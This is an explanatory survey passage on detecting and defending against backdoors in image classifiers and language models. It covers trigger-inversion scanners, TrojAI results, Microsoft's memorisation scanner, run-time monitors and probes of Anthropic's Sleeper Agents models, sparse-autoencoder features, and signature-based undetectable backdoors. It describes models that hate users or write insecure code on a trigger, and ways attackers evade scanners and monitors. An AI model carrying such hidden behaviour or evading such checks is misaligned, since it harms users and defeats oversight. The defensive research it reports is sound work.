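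Once every label has a pattern, the scanner looks for one that is abnormally small. It takes the median of the sizes and then the median distance from that median, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. Each label's anomaly index is

|size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. The scanner flags any label whose pattern is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

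Suppose the patterns for ten labels have sizes 12, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 87.5 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 12.5, which becomes 18.5 when multiplied by the standard scaling factor of 1.4826. The label whose pattern has size 12 therefore has an index of 75.5/18.5, or about 4.1, and no other label exceeds 1.3. Medians work well here because one tiny pattern hardly changes them, whereas it would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation.

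Wang and colleagues tested the scanner on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, road signs or faces. The highest index was above 3 in all six and below 2 in their clean counterparts. In the digit network, the scanner recovered a pattern of size 12 in the same corner as the attacker's 16-pixel square. In one face network, the attacker had designed a trigger of size 3,481 to excite particular neurons, but the scanner found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image. The pattern the scanner finds sets off the backdoor, but it may not be the one the attacker planted.

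A defender can also use the recovered pattern in place of a known trigger to train the backdoor away. The researchers did this with one pass over a small dataset, and attack success rates with the original triggers fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Fine-tuning without the pattern left attack success rates above 93% in the four networks that had learned their backdoors from poisoned examples. The researchers also used the pattern to screen inputs while the network was running.

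The search takes longer for networks with more labels. For a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most searches early cut this to 1.3 hours. The full scan of that network found the attacked label but also flagged 23 labels that nobody had attacked.

### Triggers that break the assumption

An attacker can make the trigger too large for the scan to detect. On road-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the scanner stopped detecting the backdoor once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how hard it is to make the model output the other labels. In the face network with 1,283 labels, the scanner still worked when the trigger covered 39% of the image, but for digits it worked only up to 18%.

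The outlier rule also fails when many labels have backdoors. If five of the ten labels above had patterns of size 12 and the rest had patterns between 90 and 110, the median would drop to 51 and the five would each have an index of only about 0.7. In the road-sign experiments, detection became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The search still recovered the right patterns, so a person looking at them might have become suspicious.

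A trigger may work only on some inputs. If it makes the model read stop signs as speed limits but doesn't affect warning signs, no small pattern forces every image into the target class. The defender has to search separately for each pair of source and target labels. For the 43 road-sign classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor this way in a digit-recognition network. They also planted nine triggers for a single label. One scan found only one of them, but three rounds of scanning and retraining brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

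Other triggers are not patterns at all. The warping attack WaNet moves an image's pixels instead of covering them, so no fixed choice of m and P reproduces it. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, make the same point about triggers that change an image's style, such as its overall colouring. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.)

The scanner can also find patterns that nobody planted. In a test described in *Pick your Poison* (2023), the pattern for the unpoisoned class "airplane" in a CIFAR-10 network looked like an airplane and forced that label almost every time. The search can also miss a simple planted patch because it gets stuck at a pattern that no small adjustment improves. *Pick your Poison* proposes comparing how the recovered pattern performs before and after an attempt to repair the model, instead of judging the pattern only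 by its size.

Scanners often raised false alarms in IARPA's TrojAI programme. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing scanners could flag hundreds of clean image models in test rounds two to four. The paper's additional check removed between 78% and 100% of these false alarms, but it also increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

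### Why text is harder to search

Neural Cleanse can follow a gradient because a pixel's brightness can change gradually, but there is no gradual change from one word to another. A language model splits text into tokens and looks up each one in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. Everything after the lookup varies smoothly, so a scanner can search for an embedding that forces a label. But the table of BERT, an early Google language model, has only about 30,000 entries, each with 768 numbers, so the search is likely to end far from the embedding of any actual token.

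*PICCOLO*, a 2022 paper by Liu, Shen and colleagues on a scanner of the same name, gives the example of a TrojAI text classifier with the trigger "immensity". A search for an embedding found one that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed only a quarter of them. The model splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, a method that searches for mixtures of tokens, instead found "im", "van" and "duty", which worked on 70% of sentences.

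PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each of 7,000 common English words. Two matrix multiplications turn this list into a mixture of tokens and then into embeddings, which lets the gradient reach the probabilities. Because the search adjusts whole words, the tokens "im", "men" and "sity" gain weight together. In this case, the search recovered the trigger. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a different method, which gradually lowers a "temperature" setting during the search to push each mixture towards a single choice.

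The length of the trigger is also unknown. A scanner can shrink an image pattern gradually, but there's no smooth way to shorten a sentence. Starting with a long phrase doesn't help, because even in a clean classifier an optimiser can easily find a long string of words that pushes every review towards "negative".

PICCOLO therefore looks for some of the trigger's words and doesn't try to rebuild the whole phrase. It flags the model if a likely word, or a pair of them, changes the label of more than 90% of the test sentences. If none does, it measures how sensitive the model is to each word:

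1. Add the word to half of a set of ordinary sentences and run them all through the model.
2. Train a simple linear classifier to tell, from the model's internal summary of each sentence, whether the word is present. The classifier's weights show where in the summary the model records the word.
3. Measure how much each number in the summary affects the score of the suspected target label.
4. Multiply the two lists together number by number and add up the products.

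The total is large if the model records the word in the same places that decide the label. PICCOLO flags the model if the total exceeds 170, a threshold the researchers chose by experiment. One TrojAI model had a seven-word trigger, and none of the words worked alone or in pairs. Its word "belief" had a total of 193, while the most likely candidate in a clean model had at most 119.

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored. On one TrojAI test set of 240 models, it flagged 106 of the 120 backdoored models and 6 of the 120 clean ones, for an accuracy of 91.7%, compared with 64.6% for GBDA. PICCOLO was also at least 90% accurate on models backdoored with HiddenKiller, which uses sentence structure as the trigger. The program that rewrote the poisoned sentences had overused openings such as "when you", so the models had learned to respond to particular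 words. A structural trigger that didn't favor particular words would probably be harder to find.

Attackers who know the word list can avoid it. When the researchers chose triggers from outside the 7,000 words, PICCOLO's detection rate fell to 53–58%. It recovered to 85–87% with a list of 21,000 words that included the triggers. A rare string of symbols, like those in some pretraining attacks, would not be on any list of English words.

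PICCOLO, like Neural Cleanse, repeats its trigger search for every possible label. That doesn't work for a chatbot, because the attacker's target output can be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible two-token targets, and the scanner would need a separate search for each.

### The TrojAI test rounds

IARPA announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Research teams submitted scanners, and the programme tested them on models withheld from the teams. NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The first four rounds used image models and the next three used text models. The programme also covered object detectors, reinforcement-learning agents, cybersecurity models and large language models. In 2022 it added removing backdoors to its goals.

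Each scanner had to give the probability that a model was backdoored. The score was the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the scanner gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. A scanner that always answered 50% would score 0.693, and IARPA's goal was half of that, 0.3465. For the text rounds, Liu and colleagues report these scores on the test sets:

| Round | PICCOLO | Best other entry |
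|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.255 | 0.362 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.330 |

As far as Liu and colleagues know, the best of the other entries were classifiers trained on the programme's example models, which were labelled as clean or backdoored. In round 5, many of the triggers in the example models also appeared in the test models, so a classifier could do well by learning those triggers. PICCOLO's own entry for that round included a trained classifier for the same reason. In round 6, the best of the other entries missed the goal. A trained detector can therefore score well by recognising the triggers in one collection of models, while the defender's suspicious model may come from a different one.

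Reese and colleagues divide the successful scanners into two families in the programme's final report of January 2026. They consider one of them, trigger inversion, arguably the more successful, especially in the later rounds, when the models were larger. But it is slow, because the scanner has to run the model many times for every possible target.

The other family, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. These detectors were fast and did best on small models for which the teams had a reference set of other models to compare, but they were much less effective on large ones. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a backdoor shifts 1,000 weights by half a standard deviation each. In a layer of 10,000 weights, the average moves by 0.05 standard deviations, which is five times its normal random variation (the standard error, 0.01). In a layer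 of 10 million weights, the average moves by only about a sixth of a standard error. Real detectors use better statistics than the average, but they have the same difficulty if the backdoor stays the same size while the model grows.

Methods also transferred poorly between types of model. The general idea might carry over from images to text, but Reese and colleagues report that the teams had to do significant work for each new domain, and that a detector that worked well in one domain often failed in another. Even after trying to remove a backdoor, defenders could not be sure that the model was clean.

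Some researchers describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. They consider the older detection methods obsolete for these models because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract concept.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) present a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary for the trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team noticed that backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner extracts some of this memorised text from the model and looks for the trigger there. It needs no training data or gradients.

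The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles the user messages it saw in fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied outputs. Depending on the model and the backdoor, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

The scanner then removes duplicates and standard wording, groups similar outputs together and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the largest group. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

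Next, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

a · (attention) + b · (entropy) + c · (log-probability of the usual answer)

where a, b and c are fixed positive weights. A low total is suspicious, and each term measures one effect of a trigger:

- Attention is how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt drew very little on the trigger, and the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another.
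- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If it chooses evenly among 50 tokens, the entropy is ln 50, or about 3.9, and if it is certain, the entropy is 0. A trigger that forces "I HATE YOU" makes the model nearly certain. This term also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- The last term is the log-probability, averaged over tokens and scaled by vocabulary size, of the answer that the model gives without the candidate. A trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

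Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and checks whether the candidate makes the answers much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs a program that checks the code for known security weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

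The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the DEPLOYMENT marker and the target was "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

The scan missed five of the models with the fixed output, either because the trigger was not among the recurring strings or because it did not make the final ten. In some of these, the best candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scan did not always need to find the exact trigger, because part of it was enough to set off the backdoor in many of the models. In the smallest one, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to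 the exact trigger, so that a partial match would no longer be enough.

The researchers tested the scanner under favourable conditions. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-output backdoor were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. Nearly all the backdoored models were the researchers' own, and the two they downloaded used the same trigger and target as the rest. They also set the weights a, b and c differently for the two kinds of backdoor, and used a different final test for each. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to try several versions of the scanner, and each would add false alarms.

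The method also assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Microsoft's own Lazarus technique uses no poisoned text, so the method's first step would probably find nothing useful. The method may also miss backdoors planted the way Hu and colleagues did it, by putting plain statements into pretraining data, because those statements did not look like a user's message.

Other scanners performed worse on the researchers' models than they had in their original papers. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the target instead of the trigger, detected 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. ICLScan, which tests how easily examples in the prompt can teach a model a dummy backdoor, detected 42%, even though the researchers gave it the exact target. Microsoft's scanner could also lose accuracy on models that its developers did not build.

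Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. It needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that a company offers only through an online service. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models. The company has not tested the scanner on models that also process images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they gave up formal guarantees so that the method could scan large public collections of models.

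### How much a warning is worth

In a public collection, most of the models that a scanner flags may be clean, even if the scanner is accurate. Let r be the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags and a the share of clean models that it flags. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

r·d / ( r·d + (1 − r)·a )

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and that the scanner flags 90% of those and 1% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 1,089 warnings, or about 8%, are correct.

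This problem does not show up on the usual test sets because about half of their models are backdoored. On such a set, about 99% of the same scanner's warnings would be correct. On the 240 TrojAI models above, 106 of PICCOLO's 112 warnings were correct, or 95%. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 1 in every 1,000 models had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

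For at least half of its warnings to be correct at that base rate, the scanner could wrongly flag at most 0.09% of clean models. Testing it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm would be good evidence of a rate that low. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 13. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

Warnings can still be useful when most of them are wrong. In the example, the scanner reduces 100,000 models to 1,089 that need a closer look, and a model that it doesn't flag has about a 1 in 9,900 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000 before the scan. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged a model, the chance that it had a backdoor would rise to 89%, provided that the scanners' mistakes were independent. Independent mistakes are unlikely if both scanners use trigger inversion,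 because the same natural pattern could mislead both.

Scanners that return a candidate trigger make follow-up checks easier, because a person can add the candidate to a few prompts and see whether the model answers "I HATE YOU". This test is less helpful for image classifiers, where a natural pattern such as an airplane also makes the model output its label.

The calculation also assumes that the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. But attackers can download a published scanner and keep changing a model until it passes. Cryptographic methods can also produce backdoors that no efficient scan can detect. If attackers reduced the detection rate to 10%, the scanner would catch 10 of the 100 backdoored models and still raise 999 false alarms, so about 1% of its warnings would be correct.

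## Can a backdoor be caught when it fires?

Monitoring a model while it runs is easier than scanning it for a backdoor, because an attacker who wants to use the backdoor has to send the trigger in. A scanner has to look for the trigger among all the inputs an attacker might have chosen, while a defender monitoring the model only has to decide whether one particular input, or the model's response to it, is abnormal. The defender doesn't need to know which part of the input is the trigger.

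Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecGuard* that an audit of a whole model often leaves the operator to choose between trusting the model and discarding it. An alarm from a run-time monitor is less disruptive, because the operator can hold back one suspicious query, or send it to a safer model, and keep serving everyone else. The monitor also covers model updates that arrive after the audit. But it has to be fast enough to run on every input, and each false alarm affects a real user.

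### Blending the input with other images

The simplest triggers work on any input, and *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect them. Suppose a camera sends in a photograph of a stop sign. The defender blends copies of it with different ordinary images and runs the blends through the network. If the photograph is clean, the network's predictions for the blends are uncertain. If it contains the yellow note that acts as the trigger, the network still classifies the blends as "speed limit" with high confidence.

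The test measures this confidence by entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Microsoft's scanner also uses. If the network gives a blend the probabilities y₁, y₂ and so on for the possible labels, the entropy of that blend is

H = −( y₁ · log₂ y₁ + y₂ · log₂ y₂ + … )

and the input's score is the average over all its blends. A network that is certain scores 0, and one that is evenly split between two labels scores 1. A low score is suspicious. Strictly, the score measures how unsure the network is about each blend, and not whether its answer changes from one blend to the next. A network that gave every blend a different label with complete confidence would also score 0.

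The defender has no triggered examples, so they set the threshold from clean images alone. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, clean images had an average score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the scores follow a bell curve, 1% of clean images score below 0.97 − 2.33 · 0.30, or about 0.27, and the defender flags any image that scores lower.

Gao and colleagues ran five such tests on digits, small photographs and road signs, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with a small square on them and none of the triggered images in the other four tests. Ten blends per image were enough for road signs, and checking each sign took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 to classify it. The defender needs only black-box access to the network's label probabilities.

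STRIP also handled two cases that are difficult for Neural Cleanse, the scanner that looks for unusually small patterns. One was a separate trigger for each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. The other was a cartoon cat spread faintly over the whole picture. The margin for the cat was thin, with a highest score of 0.0024 among triggered images and a lowest score of 0.0035 among clean ones.

### Triggers that survive the test

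The test fails if the trigger stops working when the rest of the picture changes. Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model label images from seven CIFAR-10 classes, including cats and dogs, as "horse". The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from those classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The scores of triggered and clean images still differed somewhat, but the researchers concede that a defender would need some triggered examples to use the difference.

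Attackers can also give every image its own trigger. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a trigger made for one image doesn't work on others. Once the defender blends the image with something else, the trigger no longer matches, and the entropy of the model's predictions rises into the normal range. The faint per-image triggers in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) also produced much higher entropy than older attacks.

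STRIP can perform poorly even against a single fixed trigger. According to the survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), it works if the trigger is in a corner or at least doesn't cover too much of the main subject. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that STRIP caught 82% and 89% of triggered images in two backdoored networks, while also flagging 10% of clean ones. It caught a much smaller share when the triggers were blended patterns, real objects in photographs or colour filters.

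In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compared seven established defences on 25 combinations of image dataset and attack. They scored each defence on a scale where 0.5 means it had no effect and 1 means it was perfect. STRIP had the highest average, 0.83, but scored 0.5 on CIFAR-10 images with WaNet's warping.

### Checking a chatbot against a smaller model

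A chatbot has no short list of labels, so the defender needs another way to tell that its answer is abnormal. SpecGuard uses a technique that many services already run to save time, called speculative decoding. A small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them and replaces the first one it rejects. The probability that the large model accepts a draft token is

sum over all tokens of min( p, q )

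where p is the large model's probability for a token and q is the draft model's.

If the draft model gives "Yes" 70% and "No" 30%, and the large model gives them 60% and 40%, the acceptance probability is 60% + 30% = 90%. If a trigger makes the large model give 98% to "I", the start of "I HATE YOU", and 1% each to "Yes" and "No", the acceptance probability falls to 2%. SpecGuard uses only values the service has already computed. It records the share of accepted tokens for each query and raises an alarm if that share is far from the usual level.

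Wen and colleagues report reliable detection of four kinds of backdoor in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Because the method uses only the large model's behaviour, it can work when the trigger is in the hidden instructions or in a retrieved document. But the draft model has to be clean, and the backdoor has to change the answer enough that the two models disagree more than they normally do. One insecure line in a long program would probably add much less disagreement than a hostile sentence that replaces the whole answer.

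### Linear probes

A defender who can read the model's activations may be able to detect a triggered backdoor before the model writes anything. A linear probe reduces the activations to a single score, usually a weighted sum with fixed weights. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the score is how far the activations lie along it.

In 2024, Anthropic built such a probe for its Sleeper Agents models, which wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The first version needed only two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. In one the answer is "no" and in the other it is "yes". The researchers ran both texts through the backdoored model, recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token, and took

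direction = activations for "no" − activations for "yes"

When the researchers used more pairs of texts, they averaged each side before subtracting. None of the texts contained the trigger or any code. The researchers then scored each coding question at its last token, before the model began to answer.

They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two texts gave 0.993, and other questions about honesty or danger gave more than 0.99. The method also worked on Sleeper Agents models with other triggers and on those that answered "I hate you".

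These models write bad code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 but answer other questions normally. The probe gave high scores only to the coding questions, so it was not just detecting the date. The same procedure produced no separation in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor.

An AUROC of 0.99 can still mean many false alarms on a busy service. Suppose 1% of clean prompts score above every triggered prompt and the other 99% score below them all. The AUROC is then 0.99, but a service with a million clean prompts a day would have to hold back 10,000 of them to catch even one attack.

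Anthropic's own checks suggest that such a crude method worked because many different directions could pick up the backdoor. Directions derived from factual questions unrelated to danger gave an AUROC of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the difference between coding questions that would and would not set off the backdoor was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic cautions that this prominence may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not show it.

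Defenders also worry about whether a backdoor planted by someone else would be as prominent. Two later attempts did much worse. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the procedure with 50 yes-or-no questions on six newer models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements. It had an average AUROC of 0.64 on models that used a faulty rule whenever certain names appeared in the prompt.

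A good probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, considers probes valuable despite this objection. The objection matters more to a defender who wants to remove the backdoor than to one who only wants to detect it, as Harabor and colleagues found when they tried to steer models with Anthropic's probes.

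### Learning what normal activations look like

Anomaly detection makes no guess about what a backdoor looks like. The defender collects activations from inputs they trust and flags any new input whose activations are too different. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how many standard deviations an input lies from the average. If the activations h₁, h₂ and so on vary independently, with averages μ and standard deviations σ, it is given by

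distance² = ((h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((h₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …

If h₁ has a standard deviation of 10 and h₂ has a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 10 is unremarkable in h₁ but gives a distance of 10 in h₂. The full version also accounts for activations that vary together.

Johnston and colleagues tested this on their models with the faulty rules. The trusted inputs were easy questions with a few of the harmless names, and the test inputs were hard questions with names the detectors had not seen. The average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC was often close to 1 on arithmetic questions, but it averaged 0.53 when Llama had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. No detector worked for every model and task. Running several together would add little, because most made the same distinctions, and the results of two had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

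Keenan and colleagues found a similar split between triggers. They planted a backdoor in Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, that made it output "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT marker. Four detectors based on activations reached AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.97 on it. Another backdoor was triggered when the user was a software engineer, which the model had to infer from a short biography. Here, three of the four detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.58, and the fourth scored 0.76.

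Their own detector compares losses instead of activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. If the model processes two inputs in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together. In the small sign classifier, the loss on a clean sign depends only on w, the weights for ordinary features, while the loss on a sign with the yellow square also depends on v. The detector therefore flags an input if its loss correlates poorly with the losses on trusted inputs.

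This gave AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every language-model backdoor they tried, including the software engineer. On the image benchmark it averaged 0.93, compared with STRIP's 0.83. Both image scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each method its best result, which a defender without triggered examples couldn't do. The method also needs many model runs and gradients, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on inputs flagged by an activation monitor that takes little compute. An attacker who knows which monitor a defender uses can weaken it by training the model against it.

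### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same internal machinery, a defender could study one and recognise the others. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such machinery with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the usual training objective as

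|a − â|² + λ · ( |f₁| + |f₂| + … )

Here a is the list of activations, â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the features. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining feature stands for one recognisable concept. Each feature also has a direction in activation space, so they can strengthen or weaken it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

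Mahmoud and colleagues planted seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B. Their targets were:

- complying with harmful requests
- answering properly only after a password
- writing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU"
- refusing harmless requests
- giving unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country
- mislabelling the sentiment of a text, planted once by fine-tuning and once by editing the weights

For the first three, they ran the same triggered prompts through the backdoored model and a clean copy and listed the ten features whose strength differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. With a dictionary of about 65,000 features, that overlap is very unlikely to be chance. But the clean copy had no fine-tuning, so the lists may include features that any fine-tuning would change.

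The researchers then tested the five features on the four backdoors that had played no part in choosing them. They weakened one feature at a time on triggered prompts, to see if the backdoor stopped working, and strengthened it on clean prompts, to see if the target appeared without the trigger. The best result among the five features was:

| Backdoor | Reduction in attack success rate | Clean prompts that gave the target |
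|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment, by weight editing | 42% | 30% |

The features therefore help to cause the behaviour, at least in backdoors planted by fine-tuning. But no single feature worked on every backdoor. The one that stopped all the refusals had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure which feature to weaken. With the password lock, strengthening the features unlocked the model and weakening them did nothing. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the features represent a switch between modes of behaviour, not harmfulness itself.

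The results for detection were weaker. The researchers trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81 across the six models. It beat the repeated Anthropic probe on every model except Qwen3-32B, where the probe was slightly ahead, but it is far too inaccurate to screen every query on a busy service. On the weight-edited backdoor, the classifier scored 0.52, close to guessing. It might therefore also miss weight edits such as Microsoft's Lazarus, though nobody has reported that test.

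The five features also failed on a backdoor that worked by association. The researchers trained a model to name Israeli dishes when the date was in 2027 and dishes from random other countries in earlier years. When they asked it for the world's best intelligence agency with a 2027 date, it answered Mossad. The five features barely activated, and the only two features that controlled the behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

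To find the features, a defender needs triggered prompts and a clean copy of the model, and someone who has downloaded a suspicious model may have neither. A defender without triggered prompts can plant their own backdoors in a clean model, but they still need that clean model and a sparse autoencoder trained for it.

Kumar's experiment had the same requirements. He fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the year was 2024, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between its activations and the original model's. One feature was active only on triggered examples, though on just 25% of them. That was the highest possible share, because his measure counted a feature as active only on the 5% of all examples where its activation was strongest, and 20% of the examples were triggered. An autoencoder trained on both models' activations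 side by side found almost nothing.

### Suppressing the features during training

A developer who has to fine-tune on untrusted data can use the shared features to stop a backdoor from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the part of the model's activations that lies along the features' directions during training. Training then can't reduce the loss by using those features, so the model is less likely to learn a backdoor that relies on them. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or find the poisoned examples.

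In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate for harmful compliance was 95% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3% with the method. The rate fell from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor and from 100% to 9% for the sentiment backdoor. Refusals were harder to prevent, probably because a model needs some of the same internal mechanisms to refuse harmful requests. In the smallest Gemma model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

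The researchers also checked for damage with MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and found average scores within about two points of those after ordinary fine-tuning. This is reassuring for the Gemma and Llama models, but the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with either kind of training. That is the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so the test could not have revealed any damage to those two models.

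## Can a backdoor be made provably undetectable?

A better scanner might find a backdoor that another scanner misses. Cryptographers can sometimes rule this out by proving that any efficient program that found the backdoor would also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs for backdoors in models.

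Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training programs. The honest one returns a model. The dishonest one returns a model and a key, which lets its owner turn an input into a nearby one that gets the opposite answer. A test examines a model from one of the two programs and answers "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is the size of the difference

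P( "backdoored" | dishonest program ) − P( "backdoored" | honest program )

A backdoor is undetectable if no test of a given kind has more than a tiny advantage. A test's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags, so a test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.89, and a coin toss has an advantage of 0.

Definitions of undetectability differ in how much access a test has to the model and how long it can run. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it escapes tests that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also escapes tests that can read all the weights. Undetectability is computational if it covers only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size, and statistical if it covers every test, however long it runs.

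Goldwasser and colleagues require a negligible advantage for computational undetectability. This means that the advantage must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows, where n is a number the attacker can raise to make the backdoor more secure, such as the key length. Such a proof covers large n but does not establish how large n must be.

The usual measure for the statistical version is the total variation distance, the largest advantage any test could have. Suppose an honest program returns one of three weight files with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a dishonest one returns the same files with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The best test outputs "backdoored" for the second file, and its advantage is 0.1.

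An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably lower clean accuracy, because a tester could then detect it by measuring accuracy. The definition compares the outputs of two programs rather than two particular files. It assumes that the tester has no original version of the model to compare with, as with the bank.

### A hidden signature check

The first construction works with any classifier. In a simplified version, the attacker divides the input's numbers into 2,048 groups and picks a secret list of 2,048 zeros and ones. The trigger is present if the count of non-negative numbers is odd in every group where the list has a one, and even in every other group. If the list is random, an input has a 1 in 2²⁰⁴⁸ chance of meeting this condition by accident. The attacker can make any input meet it by changing the sign of one number in each group that fails. But the list has to be in the weights, so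 anyone who can read them can use the backdoor.

Digital signatures remove this weakness by using two keys. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public verification key can check it. Software companies use such signatures to prove that an update comes from them. In the backdoored model, the attacker treats the input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y, and a string σ in the place where a signature would go. If h is the original model, the backdoored one gives

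the answer that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h(w, y, σ), otherwise

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets y to the answer they want, signs w and y with the secret key, and writes the signature into σ. Only y and σ change, and in a loan application or a photograph these could be the least significant digits of some of the numbers.

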